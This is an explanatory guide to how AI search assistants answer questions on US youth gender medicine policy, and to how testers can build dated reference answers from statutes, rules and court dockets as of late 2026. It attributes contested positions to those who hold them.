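# How AI search assistants find current policy on youth gender medicine

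## How a search assistant answers a question about youth gender medicine

Youth gender medicine means puberty blockers, hormones and surgery for minors with gender dysphoria. In the United States, Congress, state legislatures, federal agencies and the courts all make rules about it, and many of those rules have changed since January 2025. People can look up current policy by asking a search-augmented assistant, a language model that retrieves web documents and writes its answer from them. Many people get such an answer without asking for one, because Google places a generated summary, the AI Overview, above its ordinary search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites Google's count of more than 2 billion users.

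A family might ask a search assistant, "Can a 15-year-old get puberty blockers through Medicaid?" To answer correctly, the assistant must know which state the patient lives in, the date, what the drug is for and who pays.

### The treatments and the two programmes

Gender dysphoria is the diagnosis for distress at a mismatch between a person's sex and their sense of their gender. Puberty blockers are drugs that halt the physical changes of puberty by suppressing sex hormones. They can prevent changes but cannot undo them, as a lawyer for four teenage patients told a federal judge (New Hampshire Bulletin, *NH trans teens ask judge to pause rule banning Medicaid-funded gender-affirming care*, 2026). Cross-sex hormones (testosterone or oestrogen) bring on some of the physical traits of the other sex. Surgery on the chest or genitals is very rare among minors.

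Medicaid pays for medical care for people with limited income and resources. States run it under federal oversight, and the federal government matches their spending. The Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP) gives states federal money to cover low-income children under 19 through Medicaid, a separate programme, or both.

Publishers use different names for the treatments. The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) uses "sex-rejecting procedures" in *Medicaid Program; Prohibition on Federal Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance Program Funding* (2026), while the health policy organisation KFF uses "gender-affirming care" in *New Regulation Prohibits Federal Medicaid Funds From Covering Gender-Affirming Medical Care* (2026). KFF's term is also broader, because it includes counselling and psychotherapy, while the CMS term covers only drugs and operations. The sentence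 "Medicaid no longer pays for gender-affirming care" is therefore too broad even in a state where Medicaid has stopped paying for the drugs.

### What the answer depends on

Since 13 October 2026, a federal rule has barred federal Medicaid money for these treatments in patients under 18. States may still pay with their own money, and they have made different choices. Watermark Out News' *Va. Medicaid, CHIP ends coverage of gender-affirming care for minors* (2026) reports that Virginia's programme stopped paying the same day. California is moving payment to a grant programme funded only by the state, according to LGB Courage Coalition's *The Weekly News Roundup*, a newsletter critical of the treatments. For a 15-year-old in Virginia, the answer to whether Medicaid covers treatment could therefore be yes on 12 October and no on the 13th. The rule changed less in much of the country because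 27 states already restricted the treatments, by KFF's count.

Whether the rule covers a prescription depends on its purpose as well as the drug. The law firm Hall Render (2026) quotes the rule's definition, which covers any drug or surgery that "attempts to align a child's physical appearance or body with an asserted identity". Doctors also give puberty blockers to children whose puberty starts abnormally early, and that use falls outside the definition. A diagnosis of early puberty would raise questions if the patient were 15. A client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *CMS’s Final Rule Bans Federal Medicaid Funding for Youth Gender-Affirming Care* (2026), reports that the federal health department has flagged as potentially improper nearly $11 million in claims under that diagnosis for patients aged 13 to 17.

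The federal limit applies to patients under 18 in Medicaid and under 19 in a separate CHIP, so the two programs treat a 15-year-old the same way but an 18-year-old differently. News reports can easily miss this difference. WVTF's *Spanberger blames Trump for Virginia cutting Medicaid coverage for trans youth healthcare* (2026) says Virginia is ending Medicaid coverage of the treatments for everyone under 19, while Watermark Out News gives the two limits separately. The federal rule allows private insurers to keep covering the treatments if state law does too.

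In New Hampshire, the answer also depends on a fifth variable, whether the patient has already started treatment. The legislature banned the treatments for minors in 2025 but exempted those already receiving them. Even for exempt patients, federal Medicaid money for the blockers ended in October. The four patients whose lawyer spoke in court have asked the judge to pause the federal rule.

Even the word "get" is ambiguous, because a treatment can be legal and covered by insurance while no nearby clinic offers it. Baystate Health, a large Massachusetts provider, stopped providing puberty blockers and hormones to patients under 19 in February 2026 and plans to resume on 15 December, according to OUT FRONT Magazine's *Major MA Medical Provider Reinstates Gender-Affirming Care for Trans Youth* (2026).

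### The kinds of rule that get confused

California's Department of Health Care Services (DHCS) runs Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid programme. Its *Medi-Cal Benefits* page lists two executive orders, a letter to state Medicaid directors, a declaration by the federal health secretary, three proposed rules and several lawsuits. These have very different legal force, but a model that reads them in one passage can easily report them all as "the law".

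- A statute comes from Congress or a state legislature and binds everyone within its reach, government agencies included. New Hampshire's ban of 2025 is one.
- An executive order comes from the president and directs federal agencies. It does not by itself bind a doctor or a state. Governors issue their own orders to state agencies.
- A proposed rule is an agency's draft, open to public comment, and it binds nobody. CMS (2025) proposed to bar hospitals in Medicare and Medicaid from performing these treatments on minors; in August 2026, Crowell & Moring noted, that was still only a proposal.
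- A final rule comes from an agency after the comment period and binds those it regulates from its effective date. CMS published the Medicaid rule on 13 August 2026, two months before it began to bind. It tells state Medicaid agencies what they may not pay for, and it forbids no doctor to prescribe.
- A court order comes from a judge and binds the parties to the case, along with anyone else the order covers. A judge can also vacate a rule, which strips it of legal force.
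- Agency guidance is an agency's account of how it reads the law and what it expects others to do. It cannot create a new legal duty of its own, though states and hospitals that depend on federal money often follow it as if it could.
- A professional guideline comes from a medical society and advises clinicians. It has no legal force of its own, but insurers and courts may consult it when they decide what counts as accepted practice.

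A search assistant can easily overstate whom a court order protects. In a case about federal HIV grants, Judge William G. Young threw out conditions that kept grant recipients from providing gender-affirming care. According to OUT FRONT Magazine's *Federal Judge Overturns Trump Administration Restrictions on HIV Care for Transgender Patients*, his ban on enforcing similar policies protects the plaintiffs and those members of the medical associations who receive the grants, a detail that a summary would drop. The order does not protect a 15-year-old on Medicaid. Filing a lawsuit also does not by itself change a rule. McCrear and Hall-Partyka (2026) report in *Medicaid Gender Care Rule May Face Uphill Legal Battle* that 21 states and the District of Columbia sued over the Medicaid rule in early September, but it took effect on schedule.

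Official sites and news reports also blur the categories. CMS (2026) listed the binding Medicaid rule on the federal health department's guidance portal. *Judge blocks Trump administration's Medicaid rule forcing sick recipients to prove frailty*, an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News about a separate Medicaid dispute, uses both "guidance" and "rule" for the same document. An assistant that sorts documents by their labels will misclassify some. It does better to check who issued each document, under what authority, and whether it has taken effect.

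The declaration that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. issued in December 2025 doesn't fit neatly into any of the seven kinds. It threatened to exclude providers of these treatments from Medicare and Medicaid. According to Crowell & Moring, a federal court in Oregon found it unlawful in April 2026, ruling that the government had no authority to set standards of care that override professionally recognised ones.

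### From the question to the answer

The assistant first decides whether to search. If it does not, it writes from its parameters, the numerical values set during training. Training data end at a cut-off date, so nothing published later can shape the answer. A model with a cut-off in June 2026 could draw on the December 2025 proposal to end federal funding, but not on the final rule of August 2026. If someone in Virginia asked it the Medicaid question in November, it would probably give the summer's answer, and nothing in the text would show that the answer was old.

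Google decides for each search whether to show an AI Overview. Xu and colleagues sent it 55,393 trending queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7% of them. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of other queries, and were markedly less common for politically sensitive topics. The 15-year-old's query is phrased as a question, which makes an overview more likely, but its subject may make one less likely. Google does not publish its criteria, so nobody outside the company can say in advance whether one will appear.

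When the assistant searches, it rewrites the question as one or more queries, perhaps "Medicaid puberty blockers under 18 2026". If the user named no state, the query probably won't either, unless the assistant asks for or infers a location. The wording also affects the results. "Sex-rejecting procedures" tends to match CMS documents and the legal alerts that quote them, while "gender-affirming care" tends to match KFF, state agencies and much of the press.

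The search system runs these queries against an index of stored copies of web pages, which can be older than the live pages. For example, *What cuts to Medi-Cal youth gender-affirming care could mean for California's budget* (2026), an article by the Los Angeles news outlet LAist, originally said that two state funds could help fill the gap in Medi-Cal money. LAist corrected the article on 19 August 2026 because the state had not earmarked the funds for that use. The live page includes the correction, which a copy stored that morning would lack.

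The search system then ranks the retrieved pages and passes only those near the top to the model. An auditor cannot tell which pages were selected for an AI Overview from the ordinary results beneath it. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query.

The model often receives passages instead of whole pages, and a passage can be missing the page's date or the paragraph that qualifies it. On the DHCS page, for example, the date of the last update is on the final line, far below the list of federal actions.

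Last, the model writes its answer and attaches citations, but a cited page may not support the claim linked to it. Xu and colleagues split the AI Overviews they had collected into 98,020 single claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. The cited text contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims. Another 7.0% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve, so a few of those may rest on material their software missed. These results are much better than those of an earlier evaluation they cite, in which 50% to 90% of statements from models with web access lacked full support. However, Xu and colleagues used trending searches across 19 categories, and the rate for questions about Medicaid and puberty blockers could differ.

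### Three ways the answer goes wrong

A wrong answer can come from a stale source, a one-sided selection of sources, or a misreading of a good source.

A stale source was correct when written but no longer is. The DHCS page, last updated on 22 April 2026, lists the Medicaid funding ban among proposed rules. That was accurate in April, but an assistant that repeated it in November would be wrong. A source can also go stale within weeks. On 13 October, *Colorado and Michigan Become the Latest Blue States to Quietly End Medicaid* (Vaca, 2026), a newsletter article supportive of the treatments, listed Michigan among the states ending Medicaid support. By 16 November, *Connecticut and Rhode Island Capitulate to Trump Pressure, Cut Medicaid Coverage* (Vaca, 2026) reported that Michigan was committing state funds.

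A one-sided selection of pages can produce a misleading answer even if every page is current. KFF describes gender-affirming care as "a best medical practice". In its press release, CMS (2026) contrasts treatments backed by the best evidence with "experimental interventions that carry potentially irreversible consequences for minors". An assistant that retrieved only one of these pages would present a disputed judgement as settled. Fierce Healthcare reports both the government's position and the leading medical associations' disagreement, so an assistant that retrieved its article could at least attribute each view to those who hold it.

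A search assistant can misread a policy because of the source's own summary. A key takeaway at the top of Crowell & Moring's alert is that federal funding remains available for six months for minors "currently receiving SRP-related therapies" (SRP is short for the CMS term). Further down, the alert correctly limits the six months to cross-sex hormones. A model that received only the first passage could tell a 15-year-old on puberty blockers that federal coverage lasts until April 2027, although it ended on 13 October. The answer would still cite a competent law firm's page on the right rule. Better sources alone would not fix this. Xu and colleagues found that the quality of a source was largely independent of the accuracy of the claims drawn from it.

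An accurate quotation can mislead in the same way. The New Hampshire Bulletin quotes the judge at the October hearing as saying "There's none" about states that had continued to fund the care. The LGB Courage Coalition, citing the ACLU of Virginia, a civil liberties group, counted at least nine that would pay with their own money. The judge's remark was not a finding of fact, and an assistant that cited it as one would give a 15-year-old in California the wrong answer.

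## Establishing what US law says on a given date

Before marking an assistant's answer, a tester needs a reference answer, which is the correct answer for a given place and date. The tester takes it from primary sources, which are the statutes, regulations and court orders that make or state the rules. Questions about youth gender medicine usually need several primary sources, because a state statute, a federal rule and a court order can all apply to the same prescription.

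### The procedure

1. Fix the facts. Write down the state, the patient's age, the treatment and its purpose, who pays, and the date. Add whether the patient has already started treatment, because some bans exempt existing patients.
2. Find the rule. Read the statute in the state's code or the regulation in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of rules. Note the effective date, the exceptions and any expiry date.
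3. Check the docket, which is a court's dated list of the filings and orders in a case. Look for any order that stops officials from enforcing the rule, then for any later order that undoes it. Appeals have dockets of their own.
4. Record the date of the check, and the date of the newest document behind each statement.

The third step requires knowing four kinds of court order. A temporary restraining order is a short emergency block. A preliminary injunction lasts while the case runs, and a permanent injunction is issued at the end. A stay suspends a rule or another court's order, usually during an appeal. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Gender-affirming Care* page, which follows one federal lawsuit, is a good model of a docket record because it links to the trial and appeal dockets and gives each order a dated entry. That case went from complaint to restraining order to preliminary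 injunction between 7 and 28 February 2025, so a mid-February news report was out of date by the end of the month.

Recording dates keeps readers from mistaking an old report for a new one. Trau (2026), in *What the Supreme Court decisions mean for Ohioans*, reported on 30 June that Ohio's highest court had not yet ruled on the state's ban. A tester who has only that report in December can write "undecided on 30 June 2026", but has to check the docket before writing that the case is still undecided.

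### What the Supreme Court decided in Skrmetti

The leading case on state bans is *United States v. Skrmetti*, which the Supreme Court decided on 18 June 2025. Three transgender minors, their parents and a doctor had challenged Tennessee's 2023 ban, Senate Bill 1 (SB1), under the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution.

The outcome depended on how closely the Court would examine the law. Most laws face only rational basis review, under which a court upholds a law if any conceivable set of facts could justify it. A law that classifies people by sex faces heightened scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law serves an important objective through means substantially related to it.

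The challengers argued that SB1 classifies by sex, because a teenager whose sex is male can receive testosterone to live as a male and one whose sex is female cannot. The majority disagreed. In its view, SB1 classifies only by age and medical use, since no minor of either sex may have the drugs for gender dysphoria and minors of either sex may have them for other conditions. If a transgender boy's sex were male, he would still need a different diagnosis to get testosterone. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, compared SB1 to a law against attending religious services "inconsistent with" a child's religion, which would plainly classify by religion. The majority replied that a limit on particular drugs for particular uses is a different kind of rule. It applied rational basis review and accepted Tennessee's findings about sterility, later regret and unknown long-term effects as sufficient reason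 for the law. Six justices voted to uphold the law and three dissented.

The decision left a good deal open:

- The Court did not decide whether transgender people are a group whose unequal treatment calls for heightened scrutiny. It held that SB1 did not raise the question.
- It declined to say whether *Bostock v. Clayton County*, its 2020 ruling that firing someone for being transgender is sex discrimination, applies outside employment law.
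- It took up only the equal protection question. Claims that a ban violates parents' rights under the Due Process Clause, or violates a state's own constitution, remained available.
- It did not rule on SB1's surgery ban, because the trial court had found that these plaintiffs had no standing to challenge it.

*Skrmetti* lets states ban these treatments but doesn't require them to. The Court also left the medical dispute to voters and legislatures. An assistant is therefore wrong if it writes that the Supreme Court banned the treatments or found them unsafe.

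The published decision opens with a syllabus, a summary written by a court official and marked as not part of the opinion. A model that reads documents in passages may receive only those pages, in which case it will get the holding right but may quote the summary as the Court's words. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), written for members of Congress, is a shorter and equally sober account.

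### Counting the state bans

KFF's *Policy Tracker*, last updated on 19 May 2026, lists 25 bans in place. That figure already excludes Montana and Arkansas, where courts have blocked the bans, so 27 states have passed restrictions in total. Because the tracker mentions the two blocked bans after giving the figure of 25, a reader could easily subtract them a second time. Choi's *See where gender identity care is restricted and where it’s protected* gave KFF's total as 27 in the summer of 2025. Windy City Times' *more than half of transgender youth* (2026) reports the same total from the Williams Institute, a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles. The institute found that four states passed restrictions in 2025, but only Kansas was new to the list; Arkansas, New Hampshire and West Virginia extended existing laws.

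An older KFF article, *Half of All U.S. States Limit or Prohibit Youth Access*, also gives the number 25, but as the count of all states that had passed a restriction by then.

KFF's Arkansas entry may be wrong. It describes a permanent injunction that rests partly on due process, which would explain why the injunction survived *Skrmetti*. However, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Arkansas, appears to have reversed that injunction in August 2025, nine months before KFF's update. If so, 26 of the 27 restrictions are in force. The docket of the case, *Brandt v. Griffin*, would show whether the injunction was reversed.

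Colorado voters added another restriction in November 2026 by passing Proposition 135, which forbids health professionals from knowingly performing surgery on a minor "for the purpose of altering biological sex characteristics". It received 51.92% of the vote, according to Watermark Out News' *Anti-trans ballot measures pass in four states, setting up new legal battles* (2026). The count in any tracker that includes surgery-only laws will presumably rise to 28.

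### How the bans differ

Arizona's ban covers only what the statute calls "irreversible gender reassignment surgery" on patients under 18. Tennessee's covers puberty blockers, hormones and surgery. Ohio's covers drugs and surgery, and also requires counsellors to get permission from a parent or guardian before treating a minor for gender dysphoria, according to the Journal-News' *Ohio Supreme Court weighs parental rights in challenge to gender‑affirming care ban*.

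These three laws set the age limit at 18, but KFF's older article noted that some states' laws also affect adults. Payment rules often affect adults too. Missouri's Medicaid programme, for example, excludes the treatments at every age. The Advocate's *Missouri Supreme Court upholds ban on Medicaid coverage for gender-affirming care* lists 11 states with such an exclusion and three more that exclude only minors, using data from the Movement Advancement Project, a think tank that supports LGBTQ rights. Such lists can leave out differences in which treatments are excluded. The Advocate includes Arizona among the 11, but Watermark Out News describes that state's exclusion as applying to surgery.

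The exceptions matter most to an individual patient. Tennessee allows puberty blockers and hormones for a congenital defect, early puberty, disease or physical injury, but its law doesn't count gender dysphoria as a defect or a disease. Missouri and New Hampshire exempt minors who were already receiving treatment.

Penalties range from professional discipline to prison. In Tennessee, the attorney general can sue anyone who knowingly breaks the law for $25,000 per violation and any profits. State regulators can discipline the provider, and an injured minor, or a parent who did not consent, can sue. When KFF counted 25 state laws, 23 carried professional or civil penalties for practitioners, and six of those states made providing the treatments a felony. A reference answer should take the penalty from the statute because those figures are too old.

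### Challenges under state constitutions

Since *Skrmetti*, opponents of the bans have had more reason to challenge them under state constitutions, and the results differ by state. Montana's ban remains blocked because a court found that it violated the Montana constitution, and a federal ruling on equal protection does not change that finding.

Missouri's Supreme Court, by contrast, unanimously upheld both the state's ban and its Medicaid exclusion in January 2026, according to KBIA's *Missouri Supreme Court upholds ban on care for transgender minors* (2026). The judges reasoned much as the majority had in *Skrmetti*, finding that the law classifies only by age and medical use. They also held that parents have no fundamental right to a treatment that the legislature considers inappropriate for minors. North Dakota's Supreme Court upheld that state's ban on 17 September 2026, according to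 *North Dakota Supreme Court upholds ban on gender-affirming health care* (Iwasaki Milbauer, 2026), a press release from Gender Justice, an advocacy group that opposes the ban. The release is good evidence of the outcome because it comes from the losing side, but the opinion is the source to use for the court's reasons.

Ohio is the hardest state to describe. Its legislature passed House Bill 68 over the governor's veto, and two families sued in March 2024. The trial court upheld the law. In March 2025 an appeals court found it unconstitutional, and the state took the case to the Ohio Supreme Court, which heard it on 24 March 2026. The families contest only the ban on drug treatment. They rely partly on a 2011 amendment to the Ohio constitution that protects the purchase of health care. The state replies that the legislature decides what counts as health care.

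Ohio's ban is in effect while the litigation continues, as WVXU's *Ban on gender-affirming care for minors to be decided* (2026) notes in its last sentence. A 15-year-old in Ohio could not have started puberty blockers for gender dysphoria on the day of the hearing, a year after the families had won on appeal. But the Journal-News describes the appeals court's ruling as a decision "to repeal a ban", and a model that read this would probably conclude that Ohio no longer has one.

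### States that protect providers

Some states have passed shield laws, which generally stop their own officials and courts from helping another state punish a provider or patient for treatment that was lawful where it took place. According to a CMS count reported by Mondaq (2026), a site that republishes law firms' alerts, 14 states and the District of Columbia have shield laws covering some or all of the treatments, and three more states have executive orders. The Williams Institute estimates that 83% of transgender youth in the West and 74% in the Northeast live in a state with a shield law.

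A shield law gives a clinic little protection from the federal government. Sixteen states and the District of Columbia are suing over federal investigations of providers, and in June 2026 a judge let the lawsuit continue, according to The Advocate's *Federal judge rules that states can challenge Trump’s campaign against transgender kids* (2026). An assistant should not report permission to continue a lawsuit as an injunction.

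### The executive order of January 2025

On 28 January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14187 on the treatment of patients under 19. Its title calls the treatments "chemical and surgical mutilation", and an assistant should attribute that phrase to the White House if it uses the phrase at all. The order tells federal agencies to use funding and regulation against the treatments. Two of its sections have fared very differently in court.

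Section 4 directs agencies to make sure that medical institutions receiving their research or education grants stop providing the treatments. Two courts blocked it within weeks.

*PFLAG v. Trump* began in a federal court in Maryland. The plaintiffs include several patients, a medical association, and PFLAG, an organisation for LGBTQ people and their families. On 4 March 2025 Judge Brendan Hurson barred federal agencies across the country from "conditioning, withholding, or terminating federal funds" because a provider treats patients under 19. His injunction also covers a separate order on what the administration calls "gender ideology".

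The government appealed that month, but the appeal was then on hold for other cases. In 2026 the government asked Hurson to suspend his injunction. He refused, partly because it had waited months to ask, as The Advocate's *Federal judge rebuffs Trump administration push to restrict gender-affirming care for minors* reports. The government also asked the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Maryland, to suspend the injunction. The Trump administration's *Motion for Stay Pending Appeal* argued that the order only tells agencies to use their discretion as far as existing law allows. Its *Reply in Support of Motion for Stay Pending Appeal* (2026) added that newer rulings had undermined the injunction, including *Skrmetti* and *Trump v. CASA* (2025). In *CASA*, the Supreme Court limited injunctions that protect people who are not parties to a case.

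Despite this argument, the Fourth Circuit denied the defendants a stay on 16 April (*Order Denying Defendants Appellants Motion for Stay Pending Appeal*, 2026). On 21 May it also declined to have all its judges reconsider the matter (*Order Denying Defendants Appellants Petition for Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). Neither order decided the appeal itself, and the plaintiffs were still urging the court to uphold the injunction on 30 July (Ferrarin, *4th Circ. Urged To Keep Trump Trans Health Orders Blocked*, 2026). The injunction's nationwide reach seems the part most at risk, given *CASA*.

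*Washington v. Trump* has a narrower reach. Washington, Oregon, Minnesota and Colorado sued with three physicians, and on 28 February 2025 Judge Lauren King blocked section 4 in those four states. She did not block section 8(a), which directs the attorney general to prioritize enforcing the federal law against female genital mutilation. In November 2025 she refused to suspend her injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Too Late to Lift Block on Trans Care Orders* (2025). The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, heard the government's appeal on 5 March 2026, according to an announcement that day by the Washington State Office of the Attorney General.

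The two injunctions overlap for now. If the Fourth Circuit ended or narrowed the Maryland injunction, Judge King's order would still cover a hospital in Seattle, but a hospital in Boston might have no injunction covering it.

Neither injunction covers section 5 of the order, which directs the federal health department to act against the treatments through its own powers, including the conditions for taking part in Medicare and Medicaid. The department relied on section 5 for everything it announced on 18 December 2025, according to an earlier alert on Mondaq. One of the proposals announced that day became the rule that ended federal Medicaid money for the treatments in October 2026. On the day that rule took effect, the statement "a court blocked the executive order" was true of section 4 but not of section 5.

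### The declaration of 18 December 2025

Health Secretary Kennedy's declaration came out with the department's proposed rules, but the department took public comments only on the rules. The declaration stated that the treatments are neither safe nor effective for gender dysphoria in minors, and therefore fail to meet professionally recognised standards of care. Kennedy threatened on that ground to exclude providers from Medicare and Medicaid, an exclusion few hospitals could survive.

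Nineteen states and the District of Columbia sued that month. In the Oregon ruling of April 2026, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai decided the case for the states without a trial and permanently blocked the declaration. He held that it exceeded the government's statutory authority and ignored the required procedure, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. That office helped to lead the case and counts 22 states in the coalition. A press release from the winning side can establish that a judgment exists, but a tester should read the judgment in *State of Oregon v. Kennedy* to find out whom it protects, then check the Ninth Circuit's docket for an appeal.

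### The two House bills

The House of Representatives passed two bills in the same week as the declaration. The first, passed on 17 December 2025, would make it a crime nationwide to provide the treatments to minors. The second, passed on 18 December, would bar federal Medicaid funding for providing the treatments to minors. Both bills were pending in the Senate in January 2026.

Neither bill has become law. In December 2026, OUT FRONT Magazine reported that federal law does not prohibit the treatments for minors, and the current funding limit comes from an agency rule. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill the Senate has not passed by then dies. An assistant that retrieves a headline such as "House passes ban" needs to check the bill's official record to see how far the bill progressed.

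### Legal status in December 2026

Where the newest evidence is older than December, the table gives its date.

| Rule | Status | Effective date | Court orders | Primary source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee SB1 | In force | 2023 | US Supreme Court upheld it, 18 June 2025 | Tennessee Code §68-33-101 onwards |
| Missouri SAFE Act | In force; limits on drugs expire in August 2027 | 2023 | Missouri Supreme Court upheld it, January 2026 | Senate Bill 49 (2023) |
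| Ohio House Bill 68 | In force during appeal (30 June 2026) | 2024 | Appeals court ruled against it, March 2025; Ohio Supreme Court heard the case, March 2026 | House Bill 68 and the Ohio Supreme Court's docket |
| Montana ban | Blocked (19 May 2026) | None while the injunction stands | Permanent injunction under the state constitution | The statute and the injunction |
| Colorado Proposition 135 (surgery only) | Approved by voters, November 2026 | Depends on the measure's text and the governor's proclamation | Check for challenges since the vote | Text of the measure |
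| Executive Order 14187, section 4 | Blocked (30 July 2026) | Signed 28 January 2025 | Injunctions in *PFLAG* (nationwide) and *Washington* (four states), both on appeal | The order and both injunctions |
| Executive Order 14187, section 5 | In force | Signed 28 January 2025 | Neither injunction covers it | The order |
| Health department declaration | Blocked (April 2026) | Issued 18 December 2025 | Permanent injunction, federal court in Oregon | Judgment in *Oregon v. Kennedy* |
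| Federal Medicaid funding rule | In force | 13 October 2026 | Request for a pause undecided on 9 November 2026 | Final rule in the Federal Register |
| Proposed hospital rule | Proposal only (August 2026) | None | None needed, since it binds nobody | Proposed rule in the Federal Register |
| Two House bills | Passed the House; not law | None | None | Congress's official bill records |

### Two states worked through

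In this example, it is December 2026, and the 15-year-old wants puberty blockers through Medicaid to treat gender dysphoria and has not begun treatment.

Tennessee's SB1 forbids a healthcare provider to prescribe, administer or dispense a puberty blocker to anyone under 18 for this purpose, and none of its exceptions applies. An assistant could get the law's status wrong because a federal trial court blocked most of SB1 in 2023 and reports of that ruling are still online. The Sixth Circuit suspended the block the same year and later reversed it, and the Supreme Court affirmed the Sixth Circuit in June 2025, so no order from that case now blocks the law. The payer makes no difference, since Tennessee's Medicaid programme excludes the treatments at all ages and federal money is unavailable too.

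The reference answer for Tennessee is no, because a provider there may not prescribe the blockers, regardless of who pays. The answer would change if the drug were prescribed for early puberty, a use SB1 allows, or if the patient were 18, since SB1 would not apply. The Medicaid exclusion would still apply to an 18-year-old.

Colorado law does not ban puberty blockers for minors. Proposition 135 concerns surgery, so an assistant that summarised the November vote as "Colorado bans gender medicine for minors" would give this family the wrong answer. At the federal level, both injunctions against section 4 protect Colorado. They stop the government from cutting a clinic's grants under the order, which makes it easier for the clinic to stay open, but they don't give the patient a right to coverage.

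Federal Medicaid money for the blockers ended on 13 October, so Medicaid coverage in Colorado depends on whether the state pays alone. Vaca reported that day that Colorado was ending its coverage, but the same article's information on Michigan soon went out of date, so a tester should confirm the point with Colorado's Medicaid agency. If the report still holds, the reference answer is that a doctor may prescribe the blockers and private insurance might pay for them, but Medicaid will not.

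If the question were about surgery, the answer could depend on the exact day in December. Under Colorado's constitution, an approved initiative takes effect when the governor proclaims the result, no later than 30 days after the official count, unless the measure sets a later date. The tester would need the text of Proposition 135 and the date of the proclamation.

### "Banned", "legal" and "blocked"

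Calling treatment "banned" in Missouri tells a family little, because the rules depend on the treatment and when it began. A 16-year-old who was already taking testosterone when the law took effect may continue. One who wants to start cannot do so until the limits on new prescriptions expire in August 2027. The ban on surgery is permanent, as KFF Health News' *Midterm Voters Split on Abortion and Trans Healthcare Ballot Questions* (2026) explains, although KBIA's report says the whole ban expires in 2027.

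In November 2026, Missouri voters also rejected a constitutional amendment that would have banned the treatments and repealed the state's abortion protections. A model could read "Missouri rejects ban" and conclude that the treatments are now legal there, but the 2023 statute did not change. *Missouri Voters Protected Abortion, Not Pediatric Gender Medicine* (2026), a press release from LGB Courage Coalition, which wants the restrictions to continue, is correct on this point and on the August 2027 date.

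Treatment can be legal at one level of government and illegal at another. OUT FRONT Magazine's statement about federal law is accurate, but it does not help a patient in Tennessee. Lawful treatment can also be hard to find. While Baystate Health's programme was suspended, young patients in Massachusetts relied on non-profit groups such as Transhealth.

The word "blocked" is clear only when the reader knows which rule is blocked and for whom. In November 2025 Bloomberg Law correctly reported that the funding orders would remain blocked in four states. An assistant with only that article would tell a New York hospital that it had no protection, although the Maryland injunction covered the whole country. A usable answer includes the rule, the place and the date, as in "Ohio's ban was in effect on 24 March 2026 while the state's Supreme Court considered it."

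## Establishing what medical bodies and health services currently advise

Colorado lets doctors prescribe puberty blockers to a 15-year-old, but a family there will probably also want to know whether medical organisations recommend them. The answer depends on the organisation, the treatment and the date. It also depends on the type of document, because evidence reviews, clinical guidelines and policy statements have different purposes.

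### Reviews, guidelines and policy statements

- A systematic review gathers the studies that meet criteria its authors fixed beforehand, and judges what those studies show together. It doesn't tell anyone what to do.
- A clinical guideline gives advice based on evidence, and its authors also have to weigh benefits against harms.
- A policy statement gives an organisation's position, often on access, funding or legislation.

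The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, mostly produces policy statements. Its spokesperson said that it rarely issues specific clinical rules and often defers to specialist societies, according to HealthDay's *American Medical Association Says Gender Surgeries for Minors Should Wait* (2026). An answer that cites "AMA guidelines" on puberty blockers is therefore probably describing a policy statement.

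England also has commissioning policies, in which NHS England sets out which treatments the public health service will provide. NHS England's *Clinical policy* (2026), a guide to its consultation on hormones for under-18s, shows how such a policy can be based on a systematic review. The reviewers defined the patients, treatment, comparison and outcomes of interest, then searched for studies and reported separately on ten groups of patients.

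The NHS found weak evidence of benefit for two of the ten patient groups it examined: patients who identify as female and take oestrogen alone, and patients who identify as male and take testosterone alone. For the other eight groups, which were patients who identify as non-binary and patients taking hormones together with puberty blockers, it found no evidence on any outcome it considered critical or important. The sentence "the NHS found no evidence that hormones help" is therefore wrong for a 16-year-old who identifies as male and takes only testosterone.

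### What "low certainty" means

A low-certainty rating means that reviewers have little confidence that the studies show a treatment's true effect. Better studies might find a larger benefit, no benefit or harm. Bennett reports in *Gender-affirming hormone treatment for children halted by NHS* that NHS England's review found the evidence on hormones too weak to show whether they help or harm. An assistant misreads this finding if it concludes that hormones don't work, or that they are safe because harm hasn't been proven.

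The planned English trial of puberty blockers shows how the uncertainty affects a single patient. The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, asked that each child's clinician state that the child "is likely to" benefit. King's College London, which is running the trial with a London hospital trust, replied that no clinician could predict that. They agreed on the wording "a reasonable prospect of benefit", according to Mr Justice Chamberlain's judgment in *Bayswater Support Group & Ors v Health Research Authority & Anor* (2026).

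People disagree about what to recommend when the evidence is rated low. NHS England pays only for treatments with evidence of clinical and cost effectiveness, so weak evidence counts against a treatment there. Supporters of a 2026 AMA resolution instead testified that gaps in the evidence "should prompt further study and not justify restricting treatment", according to *The American Medical Association Digs in Its Heels on Pediatric Gender Transition*, a City Journal opinion piece critical of the treatments. The piece argues that patient autonomy cannot justify treatment when the evidence of benefit is this uncertain and evidence of harm is growing.

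Better studies could narrow that disagreement but wouldn't end it, because someone would still have to weigh an irreversible change that a patient later regrets against the distress of a patient who waits.

### What the US organisations advise

Four of the five organisations most often cited on this subject made public statements within days of each other in February 2026. HealthDay and The Advocate's *Two medical associations update their recommendations on gender-affirming care for trans youth* both quote them. For the fifth, the Endocrine Society, the newest evidence is an editorial from December 2025. Kittleson's *Gender-Affirming Care for Transgender and Gender-Diverse Youth in Psychiatric Settings* (2025), which favours access, treats the society's guideline as current.

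| Organisation | Newest evidence | Kind of document | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) | 4 February 2026 | Press statement about its guidance | Support for access unchanged; no blanket recommendation for surgery on minors |
| Endocrine Society | December 2025 | Clinical guideline, as an editorial describes it | Different specialists should work together on a young person's care |
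| World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH) | February 2026 | Press statement about its guideline | No fixed age for every patient; case-by-case assessment |
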